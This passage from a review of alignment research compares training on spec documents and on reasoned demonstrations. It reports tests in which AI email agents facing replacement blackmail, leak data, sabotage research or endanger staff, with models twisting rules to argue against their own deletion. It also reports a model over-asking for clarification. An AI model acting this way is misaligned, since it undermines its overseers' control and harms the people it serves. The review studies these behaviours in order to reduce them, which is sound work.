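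Suppose a model prefers the affordable option 40 per cent of the time after training on neither the documents nor the chats, 50 per cent after the documents alone and 45 per cent after the chats alone. If the two effects simply add up, the model will reach 55 per cent after both. The result is the difference between that figure and the rate it actually reaches, so a model that reaches 55 per cent has a result of zero. If it reaches 70 per cent, the result is 15 points, and the documents have changed how the model generalises from the chats.

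Testing six models on two values gave twelve results. Seven were positive with intervals that excluded zero, one of them barely, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama gained 16 points on the American value but nothing detectable on affordability, while Mistral-Nemo gained about 20 points on affordability and 1 on the American value. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring and trained each model only once, so individual figures are uncertain. The effect seems real, but a developer couldn't rely on it appearing in a particular model.

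### An email agent about to lose its job

In Li and colleagues' main safety test, a model manages a fictional company's email. The model learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and it has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Researchers call such behaviour agentic misalignment.

The team's spec for this test explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, with no email or tools. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same models on demonstrations with written reasoning but without the documents, as in the supervised fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment.

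| Share of harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Combining the documents with the demonstrations worked much better than using either alone. Documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning also did better than demonstrations with reasoning but no documents. The comparison with deliberative alignment left out the RL stage that OpenAI uses, so these figures don't show how the full method would have done.

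Models in the combined condition also trained on more text about the spec. Li and colleagues partly addressed this difference by varying the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while holding the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many when the demonstrations included reasoning and a sixtieth as many when they didn't. But with enough reasoning demonstrations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and both versions took almost no harmful actions. In that case, either the documents only reduce the number of demonstrations needed, or the test had become too easy to show a difference. The ratios are rough because the team trained only one model at each size.

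In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, a co-author explained that the email tests used Qwen models that had already been instruction-tuned. In the cheese experiment, the model was trained on the documents before any chat training, which is the order the team recommends.

Baines and colleagues largely reproduced the email results. In their tests, the released models took harmful actions 3.3 and 10.7 per cent of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning, the rates were 6 and 10.9 per cent. They reused the released weights from the document stage, so they did not test whether someone else's documents would produce the effect.

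They also replaced some of the demonstrations with answers that contradicted the spec. With 2 per cent replaced, the rate of harmful actions by Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a version without the documents. With 20 per cent replaced, the rate reached 67 per cent, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the demonstrations contradicted the spec. The documents therefore gave some protection, but a modest number of bad demonstrations undid much of the benefit.

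### Explained rules and longer rules

Any benefit from the documents may not come from the reasons in them, since a longer spec also describes more cases. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third split them into many detailed rules. The last two were equally long, and the team used the same amount of training text for all three.

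Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the rules alone. They differed more in how often the models misused their rules to justify harm. For example, The Decoder describes models arguing that their own deletion was the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent.

| Spec | Misuse of rules, Qwen2.5-32B | Misuse of rules, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| More detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
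| Explained rules | 2% | 0% |

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, made a similar comparison using the written-reasoning method with Qwen3.6-27B and specs adapted partly from Li and colleagues. Explained values and detailed rules again worked about equally well, and a spec reduced to the titles of its principles worked less well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model the same rules with no reason, with the explanation that its constitution assigned them, or with a reason based on a value. The three versions gave similar results, even after later training that rewarded breaking the rules. The experiment used one small model and one training run per version, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

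The evidence that adding reasons or details to the headings helps the model is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasons help more than details. Reasons and details may help with different cases. If the shop explains that its supplier takes back faulty goods for 30 days, the assistant could work out what to do if the supplier extends the period to 45. A detailed list would help more with gifts and sale items, which the supplier's terms don't mention.

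### Ten thousand transcripts of good conduct

The best-known evidence for putting reasons into the answers comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the behaviour that the email test had revealed in the company's own models. They found that, in fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime 22 per cent of the time on average.

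The team first had Claude respond to thousands of dilemmas much like the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. The team then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, as in deliberative alignment. The new transcripts contained more discussion of ethics and values, and the best set lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. The models' separate reasoning mode was off, so these reasons were part of the visible answer.

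| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests different levels of approval for different risks. The conversation doesn't resemble an AI blackmailing an engineer, but training on the advice dataset worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that did resemble the test.

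The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader set of automated tests for misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it learned to behave well mainly in situations the demonstrations covered. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

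### Better reasons or better answers

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when they cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts. When they prepared the advice data without the step that improved the users' questions, the rate of harmful actions was 2 per cent, about the same as with it. The rate rose to 19 per cent when they left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for its models.

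That last result shows that the rewriting was essential, but as well as changing the reasons, the rewriting may have made the advice wiser, more complete or more cautious. The instruction added in the earlier experiment has the same problem, because it required openness and deference to people as well as thought. Two published excerpts show how the answers differ. One covers the model's duty to be open, the rules against falsifying records and the proper way to object. The other is mostly about the task and the rival system, and rejects sabotage in one sentence because it "would compromise my integrity". Even the weaker answer gives a reason, so the comparison is between more and less ethical discussion.

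A stricter test would keep the actions, length and style the same but replace the reasons with ones that don't support the actions. Yang and colleagues ran a similar control in mathematics, where worked solutions with mismatched reasoning helped much less than correct ones. Nobody has reported an equivalent test for the advice data.

Some of Anthropic's other changes worked without adding reasons. In RL, the team added descriptions of software tools and more varied developer instructions to ordinary chat requests. The tools were useless for those requests, but harmful actions in the dilemmas fell faster than they had without the additions. The original chat data had contained almost no tools, so part of the problem was probably that the model had seldom practised good conduct when tools were present.

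Zhang and colleagues provide evidence on whether reasoning affects the decision when a model is in use. They had Qwen3.6-27B write its own training tasks as contrast pairs, such as one request with proper authorization and one without, and then reason about them with a spec to refer to. After SFT on the best outputs, harmful actions in the email test fell from 79.1 to 3.8 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for a version of deliberative alignment with simpler tasks.

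They then switched off written reasoning in the trained model, and the rate rose to 38.4 per cent. Switching it off in the original model raised the rate only from 79.1 to 84.0 per cent. So the trained model's reasoning contributed a great deal to its decisions, although training also improved its behaviour without reasoning. The size of the increase is hard to interpret, because the model had trained on examples with reasoning and may have performed badly without it. The effect also varied by test. When reasoning was off, the model complied less often with a set of harmful requests involving tools, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks.

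Anthropic trained the models, wrote the constitution and designed most of the tests, which further limits what its results can show. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the details may not carry over to other laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* provides a partial outside check, using a similar procedure on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on chats that displayed the desired traits improved results on all four of its alignment tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them. This supports the general approach but, again, doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answers' quality. Anthropic has also reported concerning behaviour in new simulated workplaces after substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

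### Reciting a rule and breaking it

A model that can state a rule and its reasons may still not follow them. Google DeepMind's early models, for example, could list the intended traits before they reliably displayed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this gap after training models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The largest mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which the team takes as a sign that the models had absorbed its content. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, so this correlation doesn't show that any one of them acts on what it recalls.

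Baines and colleagues invented a job in which a model assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The model could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, a fixed procedure based on skill and recent workload. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who minimise cost. They then trained both on 8,192 assignments where the two rules gave the same answer, and tested them on assignments where the rules gave different answers.

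| Documents | Followed them after ambiguous demonstrations | Followed them with 2% opposing demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 46% |

The first column supports the cheese result, since the documents settled a choice that the demonstrations left open. But 164 opposing examples reversed that choice, despite 190 million tokens of documents. The reversal is reasonable if we consider only the log loss, because those examples were the only ones that distinguished the two rules. The charter model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a separate experiment with RL, a model trained on the charter quoted it word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. The team couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

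The models also learned rules that appeared only in the documents, but weakly. When the demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing worked examples of those clauses in the documents with general descriptions reduced the gains.

In another test, the team invented a version of the programming language Python with eight unusual rules and demonstrated four of them. Before fine-tuning, the largest model used the other four in 74.6 per cent of the problems designed for them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that didn't use those four, it used them in 49.6 per cent. The model had learned to write programs like the ones in the demonstrations, and it used what it had read less often.

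These are hard tests of describing rules, but less so of giving reasons for them. In the charter documents, the clerk's goal was simply to follow the charter exactly, and the Python rules were arbitrary conventions, so a model had little to help it work out a clause it hadn't seen in use. Li and colleagues' spec for the email agent gave the model much more to reason from.

Later training can also remove the effect of documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports training one model on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well, and another on scenarios in which they behave badly. After SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the two models' average results on tests of agents were indistinguishable. In Anthropic's experiments, however, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted after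 RL. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless conduct, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's documents were also stories about AIs' choices rather than explanations of a spec.

A model that learns the intended behaviour may still apply it too widely. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification, using examples of vague questions where asking was sensible. The model then asked for clarification even on "What is 1+1?" If nearly every example has the form "in situation X, do Y", always doing Y lowers the loss just as well. The team had the most success with a document that also explained when to set a trait aside, though they didn't test the effect of that explanation separately. The refund replies could cause the same problem if staff explained the 30-day limit only when they escalated a request. Every mention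 of the limit in the examples would then be followed by an escalation, so an assistant that began by stating the limit might escalate the nine-day-old kettle too.
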